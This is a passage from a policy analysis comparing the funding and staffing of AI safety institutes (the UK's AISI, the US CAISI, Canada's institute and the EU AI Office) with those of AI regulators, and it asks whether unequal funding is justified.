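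Staffing followed a similar pattern. The number of posts in NIST's laboratory account fell from 2,675 in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. Core measurement lost 120 posts, while AI gained 12 and was the only research area to grow. Some of the lost posts were probably already empty, because NIST's laboratories employed the equivalent of only 2,218 full-time staff in 2025.

Factors other than a lack of money also held back AI work at NIST. The agency had $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38 million, and it planned to spend most of the rest the following year. The federal hiring freeze that began in January 2025 may partly explain this. Giving CAISI $100 million in a year like that might have achieved less than Obernolte hoped.

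### What American critics asked for

Americans who complained about these budgets mostly wanted more money for NIST, including the institute. In April 2024, more than 80 organisations, companies and universities signed a letter asking Congress to grant NIST's full request for AI funding. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) organised the letter with four other groups, including Public Knowledge, the software trade association BSA, and the Center for AI Safety, which focuses on catastrophic risks. According to Public Knowledge, the signatories were also worried about recent cuts to NIST.

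A coalition like this would have been harder to assemble in Britain, where the open letter before the Bletchley Park summit set campaigners on present harms against the companies building frontier AI. It may have been easier in the United States partly because NIST was useful to both sides. The Office of Management and Budget said the institute would put NIST's general guidelines on AI risk into practice as well as evaluate dangerous capabilities. A consumer group could therefore support the institute without feeling that it was helping to fund someone else's priorities.

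Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in May 2024 that Congress had cut NIST's budget "instead of supporting this critical agency". She was worried about competition with China, not the institute's share of the money. Locascio's argument was closer to that of the EHRC in Britain, which had compared a budget with the work it had to cover. She said NIST was on track to meet its deadlines under Biden's executive order on AI, but that the work ahead would be "very, very tough" without more money for the institute.

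In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), another organiser of the 2024 letter, repeated the request. It urged House appropriators to prioritise NIST's budget, and cited the $55 million for AI and $10 million for CAISI. The group argued that testing and security research would help the United States keep its lead in AI.

None of these campaigns relied on comparing the institute with the FTC, the EEOC or the CFPB. This isn't very surprising, since the comparison would have made the institute look tiny in 2024, and from 2025 the regulators' supporters had much bigger problems than a $10 million testing centre. Someone who thinks the government neglects present harms can still make a good argument from the cuts to the CFPB or the order on disparate impact, without citing CAISI's budget.

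### Canada's 2024 budget

The comparison is more direct in Canada, because one budget funded both a safety institute and a new AI regulator. On 7 April 2024, then prime minister Justin Trudeau promised C$50 million for a Canadian AI Safety Institute and C$5.1 million for the Office of the AI and Data Commissioner, which would enforce a planned law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

The ratio between these figures is 9.8 to one, close to the British ten to one, but the two ratios are not equivalent because the Canadian sums cover different periods. The institute's money was for five years from 2024-25, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024*. The commissioner's was for 2025-26 alone, according to *Federal Budget 2024*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

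| Comparison | Institute | Commissioner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline sums | C$50 million | C$5.1 million | 9.8 to 1 |
| 2025-26 only, if the institute's money is spread evenly | C$10 million | C$5.1 million | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2024-25 to 2028-29, if the commissioner's funding had continued | C$50 million | C$20.4 million | 2.5 to 1 |

The last row assumes that the commissioner would have received C$5.1 million in each of the four years from 2025-26. This may be too low, because the money was for setting up the office, and a regulator usually costs more once it starts to investigate companies. The even split of the institute's money is also an assumption.

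By any of these annual figures, the Canadian government planned to spend more on the institute than on the regulator, though not overwhelmingly so. The regulator's C$5.1 million would have paid for about 34 people at C$150,000 each, a reasonable start for an office whose law Parliament had not yet passed.

This comparison differs somewhat from the British one because the commissioner was not an existing regulator. It is fairer in one way. Both bodies were new and would work only on AI, so there is no need to guess how much of a large regulator's budget goes to AI. Both would also have belonged to the same department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, so the minister could fairly easily have moved staff between them or asked for money to be moved.

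The commissioner and the institute would have dealt with different problems. The planned law covered "high-impact" systems, such as those that decide who gets a job or a service, and would have required companies to reduce the risks of harm and biased results. The institute's task was to study the risks of advanced AI, although Trudeau's announcement also mentioned risks "to specific communities". Canadians worried about present harms would therefore have had good reason to prefer the commissioner.

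The Toronto Star reported at the time that "only the smallest slice of the funding" would go towards regulating AI. It was comparing the commissioner's funding with the whole C$2.4 billion package, of which about C$2 billion was for computing power. The commissioner's share was 0.2% and the institute's was 2%. The newspaper treated both as spending on protection rather than promotion, so it did not present the institute as the regulator's rival. The government also promised C$50 million to retrain workers AI might affect, the same amount as for the institute.

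### After the Canadian bill lapsed

The regulator's funding always depended on the bill. According to The Logic, the House of Commons industry committee was due to begin its detailed review of the bill on 8 April 2024, the day after Trudeau's announcement. The institute needed no legislation, and the government launched it in November 2024 as an office inside the industry department, with the promised C$50 million (Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024)).

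Less than two months later, on 6 January 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament suspended. This ended the session, so bills that had not yet become law lapsed, including the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The commissioner was to receive the C$5.1 million in the financial year that began nearly three months later, but the office never opened.

Bill C-27 would also have replaced Canada's privacy law for private companies and let the Privacy Commissioner, an existing regulator, issue binding orders. Under the current law, the commissioner can investigate and recommend changes but has to go to court to force a company to comply. A larger budget would not have made up for the powers the commissioner would have gained under the bill.

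The government had set aside money for both the institute and the commissioner. The bill failed because it was still in committee when the session ended, not because of the institute. There is no sign that the commissioner's C$5.1 million went to the institute, which already had its own funding. The main difference was that ministers could create a research office by themselves, while a regulator with power over companies needed a vote in Parliament. An institute can therefore start sooner, even when a government wants both.

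Mark Carney's government did not simply bring the bill back after the April 2025 election. Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as Canada's first minister for AI, said that June that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited from AI.

On the original schedule, the Canadian institute is in the third of its five years and has funding until March 2029. It gets an average of C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, which is somewhat less than CAISI gets. By comparison, the commissioner that the 2024 budget was supposed to pay for gets nothing in 2026-27.

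## How do the budgets compare in the European Union?

The British comparison does not fully apply to the European Union, because the EU's nearest equivalent to a safety institute, the European Commission's AI Office, is itself a regulator. The office has just over 140 staff, of whom about 40 work on the safety of advanced models. The Commission paid for it by moving people and money within its existing budget, mostly from a programme that funds digital projects. This took no money from national regulators, which are funded by national governments. Many governments, though, had still not finished choosing their AI regulators ten months after the deadline.

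### Who enforces what

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024 and splits enforcement between the European Commission and the member states. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The most capable models are subject to extra requirements, including evaluations and risk assessments. National authorities enforce most of the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police.

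Each country needs two kinds of authority for this. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale, and it can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. Governments must also name the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can request the documents companies must keep.

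The AI Office therefore studies models, as AISI does in Britain, but it can also act on what it finds. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, which AISI can only request. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, concludes that the office is not really a safety institute. The Commission designed it to carry out the AI Act and gave it the institute's role afterwards. The think tank suggests leaving research on risks to a new scientific body.

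The office also promotes AI. *The European AI Office*, on data.europa.eu, lists six units, of which only two, on regulation and on safety, mainly supervise companies. The others cover subjects such as robotics, innovation and health. Comparing the office's whole staff with a national regulator's would therefore exaggerate what the EU spends on supervising advanced models.

### Where the AI Office's money came from

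The Commission set up the office in January 2024 and wrote down how it would pay for it. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), there are three sources:

- Officials come from the Commission's digital department, which either had them working on AI already or moves them from other tasks.
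- Money for other staff comes from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, which supports projects in fields such as supercomputing and cybersecurity.
- Money for operations comes from the part of Digital Europe that the EU had set aside for AI.

This is a documented reallocation, and a much clearer one than in Britain, where published budgets account for less than half of the taskforce's first £100 million. None of the three sources added to the EU's total budget. The third leaves less money for companies and universities seeking Digital Europe grants, though one could argue that it is hardly a reallocation, since the Commission is still spending AI money on AI.

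Some member states were uneasy about this. Kroet (2024), in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported from meeting minutes that Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among those asking how the Commission would redistribute the money and seeking reassurance that the office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it was not counting on additional financing within the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027. Kroet does not mention any complaint that national regulators would lose out.

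The usual figure for the office's first budget, €46.5 million, is less well supported. The Centre for Future Generations describes it as set-up funding "reallocated from existing budgets" but does not say what period it covers. The Commission's decision confirms the reallocation but gives no total. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* repeats the Centre's figure and notes that AISI began with more than twice as much. The figure is plausible if it covers several years, but it is too uncertain for a precise ratio.

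If the AI Office took resources from anything, it was probably from digital projects and other work in the Commission's digital department, though it is unclear which projects lost funding. National regulators almost certainly did not lose funding, because a cut to Digital Europe does not reduce the budget of, say, the Irish data protection authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces the AI Act within EU institutions, is the one existing regulator that depends on the EU budget, but Digital Europe does not fund its ordinary work.

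### The AI Office's staff since 2024

The office grew more slowly than the Commission had planned. In January 2024 the Commission expected to need about 100 people, including 20 transferred from its own staff. By May the Commission was promising more than 140 when the office began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office did not reach that number until 2026.

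| Date | AI Office staff |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 100 planned |
| May 2024 | More than 140 planned |
| December 2024 | About 85 |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 |
| September 2025 | More than 125 |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 |

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the latest official figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. She said that over 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the model evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. On either count, a little over a quarter of the office works on model safety.

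Forkast, a news site, reported that the office was still recruiting 40 contract staff in August 2026 and would have about 165 people in total. That total seems to come from adding 40 to the older figure of 125. Adding 40 to Virkkunen's figure instead gives at least 180, if the office fills every post and nobody leaves.

The office draws on several parts of the EU budget, so it has no single annual budget to compare with AISI's £60 million. But the staff costs that the Commission published for a later expansion allow a rough estimate. The Commission expected 48 contract staff and seconded national experts to cost €4.86 million in a full year, or about €101,000 each, and five permanent officials to cost €188,000 each. At those rates, 140 people would cost between €14 million and €26 million a year, and the 40 in the safety unit between €4 million and €7.5 million.

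AISI's £60 million is roughly €70 million, so the AI Office's payroll is probably between a fifth and two-fifths of AISI's budget. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because AISI's budget also pays for computing power and outside research. The EU still seems unlikely to be spending as much as Britain on studying advanced models, unless the AI Office has very large outside contracts.

### Complaints that the office is too small

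Critics in Brussels more often say that the office supervising advanced models has too little funding, whereas the best-known complaint in Britain is that the safety institute got too much compared with regulators.

In December 2024 Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called the EU's AI Office "massively understaffed". By his count only about 30 of its 85 staff were working specifically on the AI Act, and he wanted more than 200. He said Britain's AISI had over 150 people, five times the EU's capacity, and no law to enforce. His ratio leaves out the other 55 or so people at the AI Office but counts everybody at AISI, including administrators. By August 2025 AISI had about 250 staff, 90 of them technical, according to Transformer, while the whole AI Office had about half AISI's total.

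Later critics had similar targets. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced for its mandate. It contrasts the office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), which had more staff to draw on and years of experience with competition cases. It also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is four times the size of the present safety unit, although some lawyers in the regulation unit would presumably count towards the 160.

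More money would not solve all of the office's hiring problems. Transformer found that hiring took several months, that staff had to be EU citizens, and that the office was under pressure to balance nationalities. Some applicants took other jobs while they waited. In autumn 2025, more than a year after it opened, the office still had no lead scientific adviser and no head of its safety unit. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and at least two people had left the AI Office for AISI that year.

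Pay is a problem mainly for technical staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI. EU staff pay very little tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap. AISI offers $49,000 to $74,000 for policy jobs, so the AI Office is at least as attractive to a policy specialist. According to the same paper, the office has no clear plan for getting the computing power for its tests, whereas AISI has priority access to national supercomputers.

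The Commission can partly answer its critics. Asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules, Virkkunen gave her staff figures and said that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides support. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. But complaints continued after the office gained its full powers. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of both the pace and the resourcing of enforcement. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, so he is not a neutral observer, but Voss and Lawfare made much the same complaints.

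### National authorities

The AI Act requires each member state to give its market surveillance and notifying authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. British regulators have no equivalent guarantee for their work on AI. But "adequate" is vague, so a finance ministry and a regulator are unlikely to agree on what it means.

Governments must also report to the Commission on these authorities' money and staff, and say whether they think both are sufficient. Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, wrote to governments with instructions on how to report. A full set of replies would be the best evidence for a comparison with the AI Office, but it is much easier to find out which bodies a country has chosen than how much money it gives them.

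When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it expected each country to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, depending on what the country already had. Across 27 countries, that is 27 to 675 people. At €101,000 each, they would cost between €2.7 million and €68 million a year, though the actual cost would vary a lot with local salaries.

EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024) puts the Commission's own planned staff costs at €0.76 million a year, enough for four or five officials. The proposal predated ChatGPT and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The EU therefore first planned for national regulators and added most of the work on advanced models later. The British and US governments each built a new testing body while existing regulators continued under older laws.

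Under the 2021 estimate, national authorities would have between about a fifth and nearly five times as many people as the AI Office has now. That range is too wide to show which level of government has more resources, and it is only a forecast of what the authorities would need.

Governments have been slow to take even the first step. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that it may take legal action against those that fail to. In March 2026, as Marcelin reports, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for 8 of the 27 countries. The Future of Life Institute, which tracks the appointments, found this position on 17 June 2026:

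| Status | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named | 9 | Italy, Ireland, Finland, Denmark |
| Draft law, announcement or only one authority named | 12 | Germany, France, Spain, Poland |
| No authority named | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Greece |

Italy was the only one of the five most populous countries in the first group. The institute was counting legal appointments, so an authority in that group may still lack enough money. Spain was outside the group even though it had set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, well before the Act became law. Spain had not yet decided which body would be its notifying authority.

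Money is also spread more thinly when more bodies share the work. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and planned a new national AI office to coordinate them. A Dutch draft law would divide the work among ten bodies. The Commission expected no country to need more than 25 people. If Ireland and the Netherlands each hired that many and divided them equally, each Irish body would get fewer than two and each Dutch body would get two and a half.

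*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, suggests that the problem could be much worse across the EU. Even 675 specialists would be only one for every three authorities. Many of the 2,000 will probably see few AI cases and can manage without a specialist. Using existing regulators also has advantages, since a medicines agency already knows how to inspect medical devices and a financial regulator already knows the banks. But building a strong technical team is difficult when the posts are spread across so many authorities.

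### Equality bodies and data protection authorities

All 27 EU countries have named the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute. This was easier because the bodies already existed and governments could list them without giving them more money. The Commission's list has 20 authorities each for Germany, Spain and Belgium, and one each for Hungary and Latvia.

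The AI Act's guarantee of adequate resources covers these bodies only if they are also market surveillance or notifying authorities. An equality body in the same position as Britain's EHRC could therefore gain the right to see companies' documents without extra staff to read them. Their situation is the closest in the European system to that of underfunded British regulators.

Data protection authorities are somewhat better placed, since some countries also want them to enforce the AI Act. Denmark and Malta have made them market surveillance authorities, and the Dutch and Luxembourg governments have proposed to do the same. Many were already short of staff. For its 2024 report *GDPR in practice*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 people from data protection authorities in all 27 member states. They said they had too little money and too few staff, and that the volume of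 complaints left less time for investigations of their own. When the European Data Protection Board, the authorities' joint body, collected figures from its members two years earlier, most said they needed more staff.

These interviews suggest that governments are often adding AI work to authorities that were already short of resources. The AI Office's funding cannot have caused the shortages, because most of the interviews took place before the office opened and before the AI Act was final. Similarly, AISI could not have caused the freeze in the EHRC's grant. Regulators do have an interest in saying that they need more money, and the interviews were about data protection law in general.

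### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone part of the national authorities' work and move another part to the AI Office. The Commission explained in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) that countries had been late in naming authorities and that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready.

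Under the original law, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. The Commission proposed delaying both sets of rules until standards or other guidance were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the first set and 2 August 2028 for the second. The delay would give national authorities up to 16 more months to recruit, but it would also give finance ministries a reason to put off funding the new staff. Someone wrongly rejected by recruitment software would have to wait longer for the Act's protection.

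The change in who does the work affects budgets more directly. The AI Office would supervise two kinds of AI system: those built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. For instance, it would supervise a recruitment tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while the Spanish authorities would supervise a similar tool that a small Spanish company built on OpenAI's model. Parliament and the member states agreed on the amendments in May 2026, and a Commission statement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, confirms that the office will get stronger powers over both kinds of system.

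The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, which is more than the whole AI safety unit. Their duties include examining training data and source code, handling complaints and serious incidents, and imposing penalties. Fifteen would come from the office's existing staff and 38 would be new. The 40 jobs the office advertised in August may well be largely these new posts.

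The 15 transfers are a small but fairly clear case of new work displacing existing work inside the AI Office. The Commission said its staff were already "fully allocated" to carrying out the AI Act, so the 15 people's previous work will now get less attention. Most of them have legal, procedural or administrative skills rather than model-testing skills, which should limit the damage to safety research.

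The money again comes from existing budgets. The Commission put the cost at €11.9 million over 2026 and 2027:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Moved from Digital Europe's administrative budget, 2026 | €2.6 million |
| Moved from Digital Europe's AI budget, 2027 | €6.3 million |
| Already set aside in Digital Europe for the AI Office | €1.0 million |
| Existing budget for officials and related costs | €1.9 million |

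About three-quarters of the total is therefore money the Commission would otherwise have spent on something else in the Digital Europe programme. The sums are small for the EU, but this is the second time the programme has paid for the AI Office to grow.

Under this plan, the national authorities lose no money but give up some of their hardest cases, which the Commission expects will leave them more time for the rest. The Commission said that one purpose was to help countries that were struggling to find specialists. Governments could keep the authorities' budgets the same, which would give them more money per case, or spend less because the workload is smaller.

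The amendments also make it harder to separate spending on advanced AI from spending on present harms. Until now, the AI Office could leave most complaints about biased hiring software to national authorities. It will have to handle some of them itself, so the office that tests models for dangerous capabilities will also spend staff time and money on these complaints. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on rules of procedure for such cases, which the Commission had drafted by November 2026. The Commission expects the new work to cost about €8.2 million a year after 2027, when the EU's next long-term budget begins and the office can more easily be given new money.

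## Is it wrong for a safety institute to be better funded than regulators?

It isn't wrong in itself for a safety institute to have more money than a regulator, because the two do different work and one kind may cost more. British critics have a good case that some regulators, above all the EHRC, need more money to deal with AI. The case for giving AISI less is much weaker, and hardly any well-known critic has made it. AISI's work reaches some regulators, especially Ofcom, but the documented examples are mostly about cyber security, which does little for someone unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool.

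### Present harms and redress

Critics can point out that AI already harms people and that victims can rarely do much about it. In October 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a legal analysis his organisation had commissioned from AWO, a data rights agency. The analysis found that the legal routes for enforcing data and human rights would not work for most people in most cases. Birtwistle said that seeking redress was very expensive and unlikely to succeed.

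At the same hearing Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, described a Norwegian man who had asked a chatbot what it knew about him. It got his home town right and his children's ages roughly right, but it also said he had murdered two of them. The company offered him little when he complained, and he has gone to court.

Many people never get as far as complaining, because they do not know that AI played a part in a decision about them. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript of a February hearing, Lord Murray of Blidworth raised an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to look for benefit fraud. It had produced discriminatory results, and he said that the government found out because campaign groups challenged it. (The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could not remember whether the system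 used AI or simpler statistics.)

Defenders of AISI can reply that even an uncertain risk can be worth spending money to reduce. If a disaster involving advanced AI would cost Britain £100 billion, AISI's planned £60 million for 2026-27 would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.06 percentage points. Restoring the roughly £9.2 million a year that the EHRC has lost to inflation, by its chair's figures, would be worth it if the money prevented or put right at least 9,200 cases of discrimination a year, valued at £1,000 each. The £100 billion and £1,000 figures are invented, but neither target seems absurd. It would be very hard to check whether AISI had met its target.

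The certainty of present harms is therefore a good reason to spend money on them, but it does not show that they should get more than frontier risks, and Birtwistle does not claim that it does. He told the committee that the evidence on current risks was mature enough to regulate them now, and that it was also sensible to prepare for extreme risks that were plausible but less well understood.

Even with more money, existing regulators would also be unable to help some victims. Birtwistle said that Britain had no regulator for several areas where AI has a large effect, including recruitment. This is slightly too strong, since the ICO has audited recruitment tools and the EHRC enforces equality law against employers. But a larger EHRC still could not do much for an applicant rejected by software for an arbitrary reason unrelated to race, sex or another protected characteristic. In its September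 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that gaps in a "patchy and confused" system would leave people without redress. It asked for an AI bill and a new regulator, so it evidently did not think bigger budgets for existing regulators would be enough.

### Duties without money

A legal duty achieves little if nobody has the staff to enforce it. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AISI, made this argument in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, an October speech at Imperial College London. Narayan said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had little effect because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws.

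He went on to praise AISI and its more than a hundred technical experts. But the factory inspectors enforced the law, so their closest modern equivalents work at bodies like the ICO, the EHRC and the MHRA. In early 2024 the EHRC told peers that it had no data scientists or AI governance specialists, which left it shorter of AI expertise than the factory inspectorate had been of inspectors.

The EHRC would be just as short of staff if ministers had never set up AISI, or if they closed it tomorrow and kept the money. The shortage is a strong argument for raising the EHRC's grant, but it isn't by itself an argument against AISI.

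In February, Narayan partly accepted that regulators lacked capacity. He said he worried that offenders would automate faster than the people trying to stop them, and that some routes to redress worked much better than others. He mentioned a new AI capability fund for regulators but did not give its size. He also said that Ofcom had greatly increased its hiring of machine-learning engineers. This is hard to reconcile with Ofcom's own figures of about 60 AI specialists in both 2024 and 2026, unless he meant growth before 2024.

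### An institute without powers

Critics can also argue that AISI protects nobody by itself, because it can only give advice when it finds a dangerous flaw. This argument became stronger during 2026. In February, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the government planned to give AISI a basis in law. He replied that AISI had unparalleled access to unreleased models and that he saw no reason to change how it was set up.

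Seven months later the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI got its access back after 17 days. The interruption showed that a foreign government could stop much of AISI's most distinctive work with a request to a few companies, and a larger budget would not have prevented it.

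Testing can still make models safer if companies act on the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. Companies have their own reasons to fix a flaw that would embarrass them or help criminals, especially if the fix is cheap. They have much less reason to follow AISI's advice if it would delay a profitable launch. Anthropic released two models in 2026 even though AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards.

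AISI's lack of powers is also an odd reason to cut its budget, since Parliament could grant it those powers instead. MPs have mostly taken that view. In May 2024 the Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused AISI access to its models, as Wired-Gov reported. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for protecting and strengthening AISI's access to talent and the companies' cooperation, and listed the legal powers that Britain lacked. If ministers never act on those gaps, however, extra money for AISI will buy less protection than its supporters hope.

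Public opinion does not clearly favour either AISI or the regulators. Birtwistle said that 72% of people in his organisation's research thought regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points in two years. When researchers asked what they meant by regulation, people said they wanted somebody other than the developers to decide whether AI is safe, which is close to what AISI does. They also wanted governments or regulators to be able to remove unsafe products, which requires a body with enforcement powers.

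### Why a testing institute is expensive

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for a new body on the grounds that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's advice would really help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, a tester has to know which steps are difficult and which details are already in textbooks. Data protection and equality regulators have no reason to employ people with this knowledge.

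Regulators can do some technical testing. Ofcom's annual account of its approach to AI (Ofcom, 2026) describes an in-house laboratory for online safety technology, where staff have tested how easily someone could remove common watermarks, the hidden marks that identify an image as AI-generated. This is much simpler than testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but it suggests that ministers could have chosen to build on an existing regulator.

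The claim that nobody else could do the work was also stronger in 2023 than it is now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire AISI, say it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits and should concentrate on work where it adds something unique. AISI's early advantage is a good argument for founding it, but a weaker one for each later budget increase.

Staff and computing account for much of the cost. AISI has to hire people whom AI companies also want, and it does so while paying less. It also needs computers powerful enough to run large models many times. Most of these costs are fixed, since testing a model takes much the same team and equipment whether a thousand or ten million people in Britain will use it.

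A regulator's costs depend much more than an institute's on how many people use AI. If 1 in 10,000 users of an AI product complains each year, and a caseworker can handle 100 complaints a year, the regulator needs one caseworker for a million users and 20 for 20 million. So an institute can reasonably start large while regulators' AI work starts small.

The same reasoning supports the government less well now. Ofcom's surveys found that 54% of adults reported using AI tools such as ChatGPT, up from 31% in 2024, so regulators' AI work has probably grown quickly. Yet the large increase in October 2026, £120 million, went to AISI. The government could reasonably reply that models are also becoming more numerous and harder to test. Still, differences in cost explain AISI's early lead over regulators better than they explain a widening gap.

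### General taxation and regulators' other income

General taxation is a sensible way to pay for AISI's work. Economists would call much of that work a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they have paid. If AISI helps a company stop its model from assisting with cyber attacks, every hospital and bank that might have been a target benefits. Charging the companies would also be awkward while they can refuse to take part.

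Defenders of AISI's budget can add that Ofcom and the ICO collect fees, which AISI does not, so a government that spends more of its own money on AISI is not necessarily neglecting the regulators. This is a good reply to comparisons of Treasury spending alone, though most of the fees pay for work unrelated to AI.

Neither reply works for the EHRC, which has no fee-payers. Its work is also partly a public good. When it wins a case against one employer over biased software, other employers have a reason to check theirs, and thousands of applicants who never heard of the case may benefit. If general taxation should pay for AISI because its benefits are widely spread, it should pay for the EHRC too.

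### Is the comparison a category mistake?

A more basic objection is that AISI does research while regulators enforce rules, so nobody should expect their budgets to match. Similarly, comparing the cost of Britain's flood defences with the Met Office's budget would reveal very little about whether the defences are adequate, because the ratio could be the same whether the country funded both well or neglected both.

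Safety institutes and regulators do different jobs. The usual argument for comparing their budgets is that both depend on one government's limited willingness to spend money on AI risks. There is some evidence that the British government chooses between them in this way. Its security announcements in October 2026 included hundreds of millions of pounds for AISI and related work, but nothing for existing regulators to deal with present harms.

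But AISI and the EHRC probably don't compete for the same money. The freeze in the EHRC's grant began years before AISI existed. AISI's money comes mostly from research budgets, so if ministers cut AISI's funding by £10 million, the money would be more likely to go to other research or security programmes than to an equality regulator.

The amount ministers are willing to spend may not be fixed either. A minister who reads that a new model can break into company networks might become more willing to pay for enforcement, or might decide that AISI is handling the problem and regulators can wait. It is hard to say which reaction is more common.

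The objection is therefore right that there is no correct ratio of testing to enforcement funding, and that ten to one is not unfair merely because it is lopsided. It is still sensible to ask where the next £10 million would do the most good, and whether anyone in government compared the options before giving it to AISI.

### Does AISI's work help regulators?

Unequal funding would matter less if regulators could use what AISI learns. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that AISI "complements the regulatory regimes we have" because it understands models in greater depth before their release. He said AISI often spoke to people at Ofcom to help the regulator apply its powers earlier in a product's life, but he did not name any other regulator that worked with AISI. He was the minister in charge of AISI, so his description needs some independent support.

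The best support comes from Ofcom, particularly its reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. Narayan announced that AISI had found Mythos to be the model most capable of cyber attacks that it had tested, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat as Bank of England*. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's whole "cyber range", a simulated network on which testers practise attacks. Ministers then cited AISI's findings in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), dated 15 April, a week after Anthropic announced the model.

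Ofcom coordinated with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, to update the companies it regulates. Natalie Black, Ofcom's director for infrastructure, wrote to broadband providers about the "urgent challenge" of the new models, according to thinkbroadband's *Ofcom writes to broadband providers following Anthropic Mythos AI concerns*. In another letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black gave operators of essential services a link to AISI's evaluation of Mythos and said Ofcom would contact them to check their progress.

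This is a convincing example of the two kinds of body working together. AISI had the access and skills to test the model, while Ofcom knew the companies at risk and had legal powers over their security. Without AISI, Ofcom would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's own account.

Ofcom also uses AISI's work more routinely. It cites AISI's finding that in 2023 the best models could do cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and by 2025 at the level of an expert with more than ten years' experience. It says it works closely with AISI to share knowledge about AI safety and follow technical standards, and it plans to involve AISI in its work on how telecoms companies check their suppliers.

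The evidence for the financial regulators is weaker. The Bank of England planned to discuss Mythos with banks in April, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) lists the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the NCSC among those due to attend, but not AISI. A month later, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told financial firms that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. Their joint statement referred firms to the NCSC for guidance and did not mention AISI.

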